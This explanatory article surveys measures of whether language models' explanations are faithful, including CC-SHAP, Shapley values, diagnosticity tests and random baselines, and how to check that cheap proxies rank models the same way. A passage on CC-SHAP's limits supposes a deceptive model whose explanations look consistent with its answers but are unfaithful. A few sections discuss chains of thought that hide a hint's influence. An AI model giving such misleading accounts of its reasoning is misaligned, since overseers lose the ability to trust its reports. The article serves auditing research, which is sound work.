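# Cheap proxies for expensive measures of explanation faithfulness, and whether they rank models the same way

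## What faithfulness measures compute and why they are expensive

A language model can give a reason for its answer, but that reason may not describe how the model reached the answer. Measures of explanation faithfulness check whether it does. Some of the more detailed measures run the model hundreds of times on altered copies of the same question, which takes minutes per answer. This is too slow for an auditor who wants to know which of several models gives unfaithful explanations, because the auditor needs scores for many answers from each model. The usual solution is a proxy, which takes less compute and may give the same results as the slower measure, called the reference measure. How likely the two are to agree depends on what the reference measure computes.

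The auditor has to measure each model separately, because faithfulness does not reliably rise with model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scored explanations by how much they helped a second model predict the first model's behaviour. Scores rose with size across all six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. The auditor may also need several explanations per question, because the same model can explain itself differently on each run. For this reason, the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against treating single runs as definitive evidence.

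### Faithfulness, self-consistency and attribution

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose a model answers "No" to the prompt "Can penguins fly" and, when the user asks why, adds "Flightless birds". This explanation is plausible and true, but it is unfaithful if the model did not use that fact and answered "No" because most questions starting with "Can" in its training data had that answer. The text would be the same in either case. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

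Because nobody can yet read a large model's reasoning off its weights, many measures test a weaker property, self-consistency. Self-consistency is agreement between the inputs that drive a model's answer and those that drive its explanation. If “penguins” did most to produce the answer “No”, it should also do most to produce the explanation “Flightless birds”. An explanation that draws on quite different parts of the prompt is suspect. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, treat self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

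Identifying which inputs "drive" an output requires an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of the input, or each internal component of the model, contributed to the output. Here the parts are tokens, the words or word fragments in which a language model reads text. For simplicity, each word of the example counts as one token. Attribution methods give different scores for the same answer and require very different amounts of computation.

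### Four attribution methods on one prompt

Three of the four methods relevant here delete words and record how the probability of the answer changes. They usually replace each deleted word with neutral filler. Because the choice of filler affects the scores, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends that researchers report it. The table below gives invented probabilities of the answer “No” for every subset of the three words. Each subset is a coalition, whose words stay in the prompt while filler replaces the rest.

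| Words left in the prompt | Probability of “No” |
|---|---|
| none | 0.30 |
| Can | 0.36 |
| penguins | 0.42 |
| fly | 0.30 |
| Can, penguins | 0.48 |
| Can, fly | 0.36 |
| penguins, fly | 0.84 |
| Can, penguins, fly | 0.90 |

Leave-one-out attribution (LOO) removes one word at a time from the full prompt. Removing “penguins” lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.36, so “penguins” scores 0.54. “Fly” scores 0.42 and “Can” 0.06. This takes four runs of the model, one for the full prompt and one per word. The scores add up to 1.02, but the full prompt raises the probability by only 0.60 over the empty one. The sum is too high because “penguins” and “fly” have little effect separately but a large effect together, and LOO includes that joint effect in both scores. LOO underestimates the effect of redundant words. If either of two words would be enough alone, removing one changes nothing, so both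 score zero.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids the double counting by averaging a word's contribution over all coalitions of the other words. Write N for the set of all d input parts, S for a coalition that does not contain part i, and v(S) for the model's output when only the parts in S remain. Then the Shapley value of part i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

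The bracket is what part i adds to the coalition S. The fraction is the coalition's weight, which is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of all the parts. With three words, the empty coalition and the two-word coalition each have a weight of 1/3, and the two single-word coalitions each have 1/6. “Penguins” adds 0.12 to the empty prompt, 0.12 to “Can”, 0.54 to “fly” and 0.54 to “Can” and “fly” together. Multiplying each by its weight gives 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.21 for “fly” and 0.06 for “Can”, and the three values add up to exactly 0.60.

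*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of effects, one per part, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the effects add up to the output, an absent part scores zero, and a part's score never falls when a change to the model makes that part contribute more. This result is a major reason for treating the Shapley value as the standard that methods needing less computation should approach. LOO keeps only the Shapley term for the largest coalition and gives it all the weight.

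*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which masks random sets of words, records the output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words were present. The fit gives more weight to prompts closer to the original, and the fitted coefficients are the attributions. The user sets the number of runs according to the compute available. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's heuristically chosen prompt weights do not produce Shapley values, but that a different set of weights in the same kind of regression does.

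Gradient methods score words without deleting any. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the output with respect to all of these numbers. A common version, gradient × input, multiplies each number by its slope and sums the products for each token. This takes about one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of words. The weakness is saturation: when the probability of “No” is already 0.90, a small change to the numbers for “penguins” may barely move it, so the word can score close to zero even though removing it would lower the probability by 0.54.

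### CC-SHAP, step by step

CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank built on Shapley values, is a good example of a reference measure that takes a lot of compute. It computes one set of attributions for the answer and another for the explanation, then compares them. It applies to post-hoc explanations, which come after the answer, and to chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering.

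CC-SHAP starts with the answer, “No”, for which the Shapley values of “Can”, “penguins” and “fly” are 0.06, 0.33 and 0.21. It divides each value by the sum of their absolute values, 0.60, which gives shares of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35. A word that lowered the probability of “No” would have a negative share. Without this division, the answer and the explanation would be on different scales, because raw Shapley values depend on how probable the output was.

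For the explanation, the model sees the question, its own answer and a request for the reason, but CC-SHAP only uses the contributions of the words in the original question. Each token of the explanation has its own set of Shapley values, such as (0.02, 0.10, 0.08) for “Flightless” and (−0.03, 0.24, 0.03) for “birds”. CC-SHAP divides each set by the sum of its absolute values, here 0.20 and 0.30, which gives (0.10, 0.50, 0.40) and (−0.10, 0.80, 0.10). It then averages over the explanation's tokens, which gives (0.00, 0.65, 0.25). Because the normalising comes before the averaging, every explanation token has equal weight, so a “the” that scarcely depends on the question has the same weight as “Flightless”. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for the worst of these cases, which they found to be very rare.

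The last step compares the two vectors by their cosine similarity, the sum of the products divided by the two lengths:

(0.10 × 0.00 + 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25) / (0.660 × 0.696) ≈ 0.97

A score of 1 means the words of the question contribute to the answer and the explanation in the same pattern, 0 means the patterns are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. A second model could give the same answer and explanation, word for word, but base its “No” mostly on “Can”, with shares of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). If its explanation vector is the same as before, its score is 0.19. Because the two models produce identical text, only the attributions distinguish them.

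*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) applied CC-SHAP to four models that take both images and text. Text accounted for at least 85% of the total contribution when the models answered questions. When they explained their answers, text's share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points and the image's share rose, so the explanations relied more on the image than the answers had. On a multiple-choice benchmark, three of the four models had negative CC-SHAP scores. Two of those three scored above zero on free-form questions, so a model's score depends partly on the task.

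### Where the time goes

Three words have eight coalitions, so computing the exact Shapley values in the example took eight runs of the model. Each additional token doubles the number of runs. Twenty tokens require just over a million, which is about where Sarpong and Commey put the limit of exact computation, and a 100-token prompt would require roughly 10^30.

CC-SHAP therefore samples coalitions at random, drawing 2p + 1 for a prompt of p tokens, or 201 for a prompt of 100. This sample is small. Adding the tokens back one by one in a random order, from the empty prompt to the full one, takes p + 1 runs, so 2p + 1 runs would cover about two orderings, and the error of an average over orderings shrinks only with the square root of their number. LOO needs 101 runs on the same prompt, about half as many as CC-SHAP at this sample size. The difference is larger when the auditor wants precise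 Shapley values, which take more samples. The sampling also has to cover the explanation, which is usually much longer than the answer.

This computation took Parcalabescu and Frank around four minutes per example. Admoni and colleagues report more than four minutes, and they turned to attribution methods that need less computation because they wanted scores for tens of thousands of answers. Some rival tests need only two runs of the model, but one that has a helper model paraphrase the chain-of-thought took three minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank tested 100 examples per task, on five tasks and eleven models, from GPT-2 to the 40-billion-parameter Falcon. At four minutes each, those 5,500 examples would take about 370 hours for one kind of explanation. The measure also requires the model's output probabilities, which companies often withhold for models behind an API.

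A sample of 100 examples is probably enough to detect coarse differences between models, but it may be too few to rank models with similar scores. One of the five tasks was e-SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, the average score for post-hoc explanations ranged from −0.11 for the base version of LLaMA 2 7B to 0.18 for the chat version of Mistral 7B, and the next three models scored 0.16, 0.15 and 0.13. If the scores of single answers had a standard deviation of 0.2 (a value assumed for illustration), the average of 100 answers would have a standard error of 0.02, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of nearly 0.03. The gap of 0.02 between first and second place would then be well within the noise. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.01 would take 800 answers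 per model if the two samples are independent, or 53 hours of computing for each model on a single task.

Parcalabescu and Frank reran seven models three times on one task, and the average CC-SHAP scores barely changed. But the reruns used the same 100 questions, so they show that the measurement is repeatable, not how the models would rank on other questions. Admoni and colleagues also argue that the small sample limits what anyone can conclude.

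### Why a high score does not establish faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that no existing test of written explanations measures faithfulness, including their own, CC-SHAP. A real test would have to connect the explanation to the internal process behind the answer. Most existing tests edit the input and compare the outputs, and CC-SHAP goes further by comparing how inputs contribute to the answer and to the explanation. But the answer and the explanation could still come from separate pathways inside the model, perhaps with no shared parameters, that happen to respond to the same words. A deceptive model could therefore give explanations that are consistent with its answers but unfaithful. Even with full access to the internals, it is unclear how far the two computations may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

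CC-SHAP can also give a high score to an explanation that leaves out the reason for the answer, because the calculation takes no account of what the explanation means. If a third model in the penguin example drew both its “No” and its “Flightless birds” mainly from the word “Can”, both vectors would be close to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and CC-SHAP would be near 1, even though the explanation omits the habit behind the answer. A model is unlikely to get “Flightless birds” from “Can”, but in a long prompt where the user has hinted at the answer, the hint could plausibly drive both the answer and the explanation without the explanation mentioning it.

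The existing tests also disagree badly with one another, which suggests that they don't all measure faithfulness. On e-SNLI, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that passed as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test, and there is no ground truth for checking which test was right. A low CC-SHAP score is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but a high score is only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. A proxy that reproduced CC-SHAP perfectly would have the same limits.

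### Three orders that a proxy might preserve

An auditor rarely needs a proxy to reproduce the reference measure's exact scores. The proxy usually only needs to rank things the same way, but there are several rankings to preserve.

The narrowest is the order of input parts within one answer. In the penguin example, LOO and the Shapley value both rank “penguins” first, “fly” second and “Can” last, although the amounts differ. Some uses don't need the full order. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used word deletion to find the most influential word of each input and built training explanations around it, so word deletion only had to get the top word right.

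Output-level agreement means that the proxy and the reference measure rank one model's answers in the same order. Someone who selects answers for human review depends on this, because the proxy needs to put suspicious answers at the bottom, where the reference measure would put them. Model-level agreement means that the two measures rank whole models in the same order by average score. This matters to someone choosing which model to use, a purpose that Ribeiro and colleagues listed for LIME. When Jacovi and Goldberg called for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no judgment, they proposed grading it both across models and tasks and across regions of the input space, down to single inputs.

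A proxy can preserve the order of tokens, answers or models and still lose another of these orders. Cosine similarity on a 100-token prompt may depend mostly on the few tokens with large shares, so a proxy could scramble the order of the other ninety or so and hardly change the score. Random error in the score of each answer can ruin the order of answers but do little harm to the order of models, because an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 per answer shrinks to about 0.01 in the average of a thousand. An error common to all of a model's answers has the opposite effect. Suppose model A averages 0.15 on the reference measure and model B averages 0.10, and the proxy subtracts 0.08 from the score of each of A's answers, perhaps because the filler that replaces deleted words disrupts A. The proxy then keeps A's answers in the right order but ranks B above A.

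## Checking that the expensive measure deserves to be the yardstick

A proxy inherits the reference measure's mistakes, so an auditor should first check that the reference measure can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. This is hard because nobody can observe faithfulness directly. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful chain-of-thought, names two ways to approximate it. Experimenters can build cases in which they control what drives the answer, or experts can read and label explanations.

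Experts who label explanations see the text and not the computation, a problem Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Their labels are also open to clerical error. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a benchmark of human-labelled reasoning traces with four label codes, two for traces that ended in a correct answer and two for traces that ended in a wrong one. The benchmark's documentation swapped the two pairs, so anyone who trusted it would have mistaken the traces with wrong answers for those with correct ones. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from constructed cases.

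### Editing a model so that the true reason is known

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, introduced a test of faithfulness measures called causal diagnosticity. One of their example questions is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The answer is yes, because Genghis Khan had sixteen children and Caesar had three. Suppose one copy of a model is edited to learn the false fact that Genghis Khan had seven children, and another that he had eleven. Both copies still answer yes, because both numbers are more than three. But an explanation that cites seven children is faithful only to the first copy, so a good measure should score it higher on that copy than an explanation that cites eleven. The model, question and answer are the same for both explanations, so only the explanation can cause a difference in score.

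Diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that the measure gets right. For n pairs, with F the faithfulness measure, e⁺ the faithful explanation and e⁻ the unfaithful one,

$$D(F)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[F(e_i^{+})>F(e_i^{-})\bigr]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random continuous scores would give about 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks: yes-or-no fact-checking, analogies about countries and their capitals, counting objects of a given type, and multi-hop questions, which combine several facts, like the one about Genghis Khan. In the main experiments, the edit was a new fact at the start of the prompt, with an instruction to use it. They used synthetic explanations so that these would match the edits.

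The table gives their results, with Qwen's score before Gemma's in each cell. Four of the tests damage or reword the chain-of-thought and measure how much the answer's probability changes. Early Answering cuts off a third of the reasoning, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, Adding Mistakes swaps in a wrong word, and Paraphrasing rewords it.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
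|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| CC-SHAP, chain-of-thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
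| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| Simulatability (pass or fail) | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual Edits (pass or fail) | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

CC-SHAP, the computationally expensive measure that compares how the question's words contribute to the answer and to the explanation, has both its lowest and its highest score on the analogy task. It scored 0.318 with Qwen, meaning it rated the wrong explanation higher in about two pairs out of three, and 0.939 with Gemma, where it was nearly always right. On the other three tasks it scored between 0.466 and 0.598, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Filler Tokens also varied widely between models on fact-checking, scoring 0.824 with Qwen and 0.280 with Gemma. Paraphrasing was the steadiest measure. It scored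 above 0.5 in all eight tests, but the difference was statistically significant in only five, and no measure was significantly above 0.5 in all eight.

For an auditor who wants to rank models, the variation between models is a bigger problem than the low scores. If a measure works on Qwen and fails on Gemma, a difference between the two models' average scores may have nothing to do with how faithful their explanations are. The best measure also depends on the model. Zaman and Srivastava name Filler Tokens as the best overall, and it has the highest average for Qwen, 0.58 over the four tasks. For Gemma, it averages 0.39, while the chain-of-thought version of CC-SHAP averages 0.65.

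Zaman and Srivastava tested some of the measures on Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size. Between the smallest and the largest model, the diagnosticity of Paraphrasing rose from 0.74 to 0.94 on object counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on analogies. They left out CC-SHAP because it was too slow, so its diagnosticity on the larger models is unknown.

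### Failed edits and ties

The extreme CC-SHAP scores on the analogy task probably result more from the task than from CC-SHAP. Diagnosticity assumes that the edit worked, which Zaman and Srivastava checked using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If the edit worked, the explanation that matches it should have the lower perplexity of the pair. This was true of nearly all fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits contradicted widely known facts. If an edit fails and the model still relies on the real capital, the explanation labelled unfaithful is the faithful one.

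Reversed labels can make a good measure look bad. If the labels are right for a share p of the pairs, and the measure identifies the truly faithful explanation at a rate d, the observed diagnosticity is pd + (1 − p)(1 − d). With d at 0.9 and p at 0.4, the result is 0.42, so an excellent measure appears worse than chance. With p at 0.5, every measure scores 0.5. Bad labels could therefore explain CC-SHAP's score of 0.318 for Qwen. But if most of Gemma's labels were also wrong, CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 there would mean that it nearly always rated the wrong explanation higher. It seems safest to set the analogy task aside, and CC-SHAP's remaining scores are close to chance.

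The test setup may help explain those scores too. Zaman and Srivastava kept the new fact at the start of the prompt fixed and excluded it from every measure's operations. CC-SHAP therefore compared contributions only over the words of the question, and "seven children" and "eleven children" may depend on those words in almost the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because CC-SHAP still scored only 0.49 to 0.58 on fact-checking and object counting in a second experiment, where they edited Qwen's weights with MEMIT and added nothing to the prompt.

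Scores in the MEMIT experiment also depend more on the editing method than the reported correlations suggest. Zaman and Srivastava report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the scores under the two editing methods, and conclude that the choice of method does not significantly alter the results. Yet Filler Tokens fell from 0.824 to 0.459 on fact-checking. Much of the correlation comes from the two pass-or-fail measures, which score near zero under both methods. Over the other six rows of scores, the correlation is 0.89 for analogies, but only 0.15 for object counting and −0.37 for fact-checking.

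Those near-zero scores also need careful reading because the formula counts ties as failures. The faithful explanation must score strictly higher, and a pass-or-fail measure produces a tie whenever both explanations pass or both fail. A measure that flipped a fair coin for each explanation would score only 0.25, the chance of passing the faithful one and failing the other. The effect on real measures is large. With Qwen on fact-checking, the pass-or-fail version of Filler Tokens scores 0.008, while the continuous version scores 0.824.

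A continuous score carries more information, which Parcalabescu and Frank count among CC-SHAP's advantages. But ties can produce a diagnosticity of 0.008 even if the test did not pick the wrong explanation 99% of the time. If nearly all the other pairs were ties, giving half credit for each would raise the score to about 0.5, the score of an uninformative test. Auditors who compare both types of measure should use half credit so that the chance level is 0.5 for both.

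In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) avoided editing by designing tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate steps the model must have computed. They then labelled each chain-of-thought by whether it matched those steps. Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled chains from ten models on 13 tasks. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with 0.5 again as chance. Most measures were close to chance, and accuracy fell on longer chains. The best measure on whole chains reached 0.70, so it would rank the unfaithful chain higher in about three comparisons out of ten. A different measure was best on single steps, at 0.59. Both took a lot of compute and neither carried over to other settings, so heavy compute is evidently no sign that a measure is valid.

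### Models that differ in faithfulness

Testing a measure on pairs of explanations shows whether it can order explanations within one model. For an audit that ranks models, a more direct test is whether the measure correctly orders models known to differ in faithfulness.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, built such models. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. They never trained it to describe those preferences. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences well (correlation 0.82), but its reports of how it weighed the attributes hardly matched its choices (0.25). At a later checkpoint, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. They then trained adapters (small add-on sets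 of weights) on top of each checkpoint, using characters that neither checkpoint had seen. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported its preferences accurately.

Their measure resembles CC-SHAP, but it attributes outputs to internal components instead of words. It uses attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing an internal activation, to score how much each part of the adapter contributes to a model's choices and to its reports. The cosine similarity of the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference.

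The two groups' average scores differ clearly, but the scores of individual models overlap. The standard deviation was 0.26 among the faithful models and 0.10 among the unfaithful ones. If scores in both groups were normally distributed, about one faithful model in six would score below the average unfaithful model. A cut-off at 0.18 would wrongly reject 27% of the faithful models and accept 16% of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues accept that their method separates groups, not individual models. An auditor choosing between two particular models has a harder task, because they can't average over 32 copies of each.

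They also treat a high similarity as sufficient evidence of faithfulness and a low one as only weak evidence against it. For CC-SHAP, by contrast, a high score proved little. This may be because attributions to words can miss separate pathways for the answer and the explanation, while attributions to components should reveal them. It probably also matters that nobody trained these unfaithful models to look consistent.

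There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, Atkinson and colleagues call a model faithful when its reports match its behaviour, whatever produced the reports, so a faithful model with a low similarity might be producing accurate reports in an unrelated way. Second, the faithful models all use the later checkpoint and the unfaithful ones all use the earlier, so a measure that only responded to longer training could separate the groups just as well.

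In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) used two existing models instead of building new ones. They gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B difficult science questions with hints, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four frontier models then judged whether the chain-of-thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen was faithful by this criterion in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek in 54.3%.

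Jia and colleagues compared this order with those from several measures that don't use the judges' verdicts. An entropy measure records how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading only the reasoning. Gradient measures record how the answer's sensitivity is divided between the prompt and the reasoning. Both types gave the predicted order. A third measure blocks the answer from attending to the reasoning and records how much the answer's probabilities shift. The shift should have been larger for Qwen, the more faithful model, but it was smaller by a statistically significant margin.

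The hints may have caused the inversion. When the prompt already contains the answer the model gives, blocking the reasoning may not change that answer much, even if the reasoning openly discussed the hint. Jia and colleagues conclude only that the measure is biased and unreliable for this purpose on its own. The result is awkward for auditors because removing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes is an intuitive test. A proxy that matched this measure perfectly would also have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

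The successes are less convincing than the failure. Two models can only be ranked in two ways, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking them correctly. The significance tests don't rule out such a coincidence, because they compare answers from the two models, and any stable difference between the models becomes significant with enough answers. The gradient results also aren't two independent successes, because the prompt's share and the reasoning's share are parts of the same total.

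The judges' criterion can also be disputed. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint can make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful, because any short account of a model's computation omits something. Many explanations that failed the hint test, over 50% for some models, counted as faithful under other measures. Part of the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek could therefore come from how much each model writes down.

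Checking a measure against a more direct intervention can also expose a bias. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared edits to the text of a reasoning step with activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another run. The text edits overstated the steps' causal role in every condition, on a simple lookup task with small Qwen3 models. The overstatement was largest on the easiest items. Unlike a uniform bias, this could change the ranking of models, because a model that finds the questions easier could gain an undeserved lead.

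### Comparing scores with a random baseline

A measure can also mislead by giving high scores to almost anything. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested for this in attributions. ICE, short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, takes the 20% of words with the highest attribution scores, keeps them, and deletes or replaces the rest. It then calculates how much of the original prediction survives:

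$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{s(x_r)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

Here s(x) is the model's score for its prediction on the full input, s(x_r) is the score when only the chosen words remain intact, and s(∅) is the score on an empty input. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and the attribution method selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". The score is 0.72 with those two words alone and 0.50 with no words. The retained share is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

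This number is hard to interpret without knowing what other words would have achieved. ICE repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of words of the same size and reports the win rate, the share of random sets that the chosen words beat. In the example, they beat 46 of the 50, a win rate of 92%. A single answer is still weak evidence. If the other four sets did at least as well, the one-sided p-value is (1 + 4) / (50 + 1), or about 0.10, and with 50 random sets it cannot fall below about 0.02. Firm conclusions need many answers, and Basu and Chakraborty used 500 per dataset.

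They tested two attribution methods, one based on attention and one on gradients, with seven models and four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the words with the highest attributions did worse than random words when ICE deleted the rest. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often ranked function words such as "a" highest. Six of the 18 had win rates within three points of 50%, so they are better described as no different from random. The lowest win rate among the 18 was 29.5%.

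Raw scores can hide this. Basu and Chakraborty compared their win rates with the usual raw score, which measures the damage done by removing the supposedly important parts, in this case steps of chain-of-thought. The two measures disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of them the raw score was favourable while the win rate was not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a common-sense benchmark, the raw score was 0.95 and the win rate 19%. Removing almost anything from the reasoning damaged the answer, so a high raw score was not evidence that the steps in question were especially important.

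How a test removes words can also reverse its result. With Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the attention method had a win rate of 86.4% when ICE deleted the other words and 42.6% when it replaced them with words from other examples. With Qwen, both win rates were about 77%. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also found that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests depends heavily on the replacement. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two kinds of replacement and treating any disagreement as real uncertainty.

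ICE tests attributions, not written explanations, but CC-SHAP depends on attributions, so an auditor could run the test on the Shapley values inside it. The final CC-SHAP score needs its own baseline. The penguin example scored 0.97, but shuffling the explanation's shares among the three words still averages 0.65 over the six possible orders, because vectors with no negative entries tend to point in roughly the same direction. The original order scores highest of the six, but only about 0.3 above chance. The baseline would be lower on long prompts where many words have negative shares, and it may differ between models. Shuffling requires no further runs of the model.

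A tougher control is to test the measure on content that should score low. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied this control to a measure that makes a model unlearn the content of its reasoning. Unlearning irrelevant knowledge, or the same words in scrambled order, still produced substantial faithfulness scores. These controls also helped explain why scores differed so much between model sizes, so some apparent differences in faithfulness between models were side effects of unlearning.

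### Testing a reference measure before an audit

The auditor can start with about 200 known-answer pairs from a task close to the one in the audit. After each edit, the auditor can ask the model for the edited fact directly, such as how many children Genghis Khan had, and drop the pair if the model still gives the old answer. The measure then scores both explanations in each pair. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher, with ties counted as half. With 200 pairs, the standard error at chance level is about 0.035, so a diagnosticity above roughly 0.57 is unlikely to be luck. At four minutes per explanation, CC-SHAP would need up to 27 hours for each model.

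The next check compares the measure's real scores with scores from a random baseline. For CC-SHAP, the baseline uses shuffled shares and a sample of irrelevant explanations to the same questions. If there is hardly any gap between the real and baseline scores, the measure is not worth approximating. If the measure deletes words, the auditor should repeat the test with a second kind of replacement. Random baselines can require a lot of compute. ICE multiplies the compute for a single score by 50, although a run of 500 examples on a model of up to 8 billion parameters still took only about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

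Both tests have to cover every model in the comparison. If diagnosticity is 0.80 on one model and 0.50 on another, the auditor can use the measure to pick out suspicious answers from the first model but can't use it to rank the two, and no proxy can fix that. If a model is too large to test on 200 pairs, testing it on 50 is still better than extrapolating from smaller models in the same family, although the score would then have to exceed about 0.64 to be distinguishable from chance.

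## Testing whether a cheap proxy keeps the ranking

An auditor whose reference measure has passed these tests can use it to check a proxy. The auditor picks several models that resemble the ones in the audit but are small enough to run the reference measure on, gives them all the same questions, and saves every answer and explanation. Both measures then score the saved texts, because if each measure scored new explanations, differences between the explanations would look like disagreement between the measures. Twelve models and 200 questions give 2,400 answers, which would take CC-SHAP 160 hours at four minutes each.

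The auditor checks output-level agreement by correlating the two measures across each model's answers, one model at a time. The auditor checks model-level agreement by averaging each model's scores on each measure and comparing the two rankings of models.

Researchers in machine translation have long made these comparisons separately. They rank translation systems, with human ratings as the reference measure and automatic metrics as proxies. *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2017), for example, used one statistic for single sentences and another for whole systems. The two levels can give very different results. BLEU, an old metric, counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlations with human ratings were above 0.9 for whole systems translating into English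 but below 0.5 for single sentences.

### Choosing a statistic

The right statistic depends on the decision it will inform. For example, in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) compared XCOMET, one of the best translation metrics of its time, with expert ratings of 15 Chinese-to-English systems.

Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are n models without ties, and δ is the difference between a model's two ranks,

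$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For XCOMET and the experts, the squared differences add up to 32, so rho is 0.94. Because the differences are squared, one model that moves six places lowers rho as much as 36 models that move one place each. Rho therefore suits an auditor who publishes a full ranking and can tolerate small errors but not large ones.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of models. If C pairs have the same order under both measures and D pairs have opposite orders,

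$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

XCOMET ordered 95 of the 105 pairs the same way as the experts, so tau is 0.81. Translation researchers call the share of pairs ordered alike pairwise accuracy, and here it is 90%. Without ties, it always equals (1 + tau)/2. Of rho, tau and pairwise accuracy, the last is the easiest to use when choosing between two models. All three describe the same ranking, so a study that reports a rho of 0.94 has not necessarily found a better proxy than one that reports a tau of 0.81.

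Many older studies used Pearson's correlation, which compares scores rather than ranks. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) criticised this because a few outlying systems can disproportionately affect the result. Suppose 11 models show no correlation between proxy and reference, and the auditor adds a much weaker model that scores five standard deviations below their average on both measures. Pearson's correlation rises from 0 to 0.68, while Spearman's rho rises only to 0.23. Adding GPT-2 to a set of current models could have this effect.

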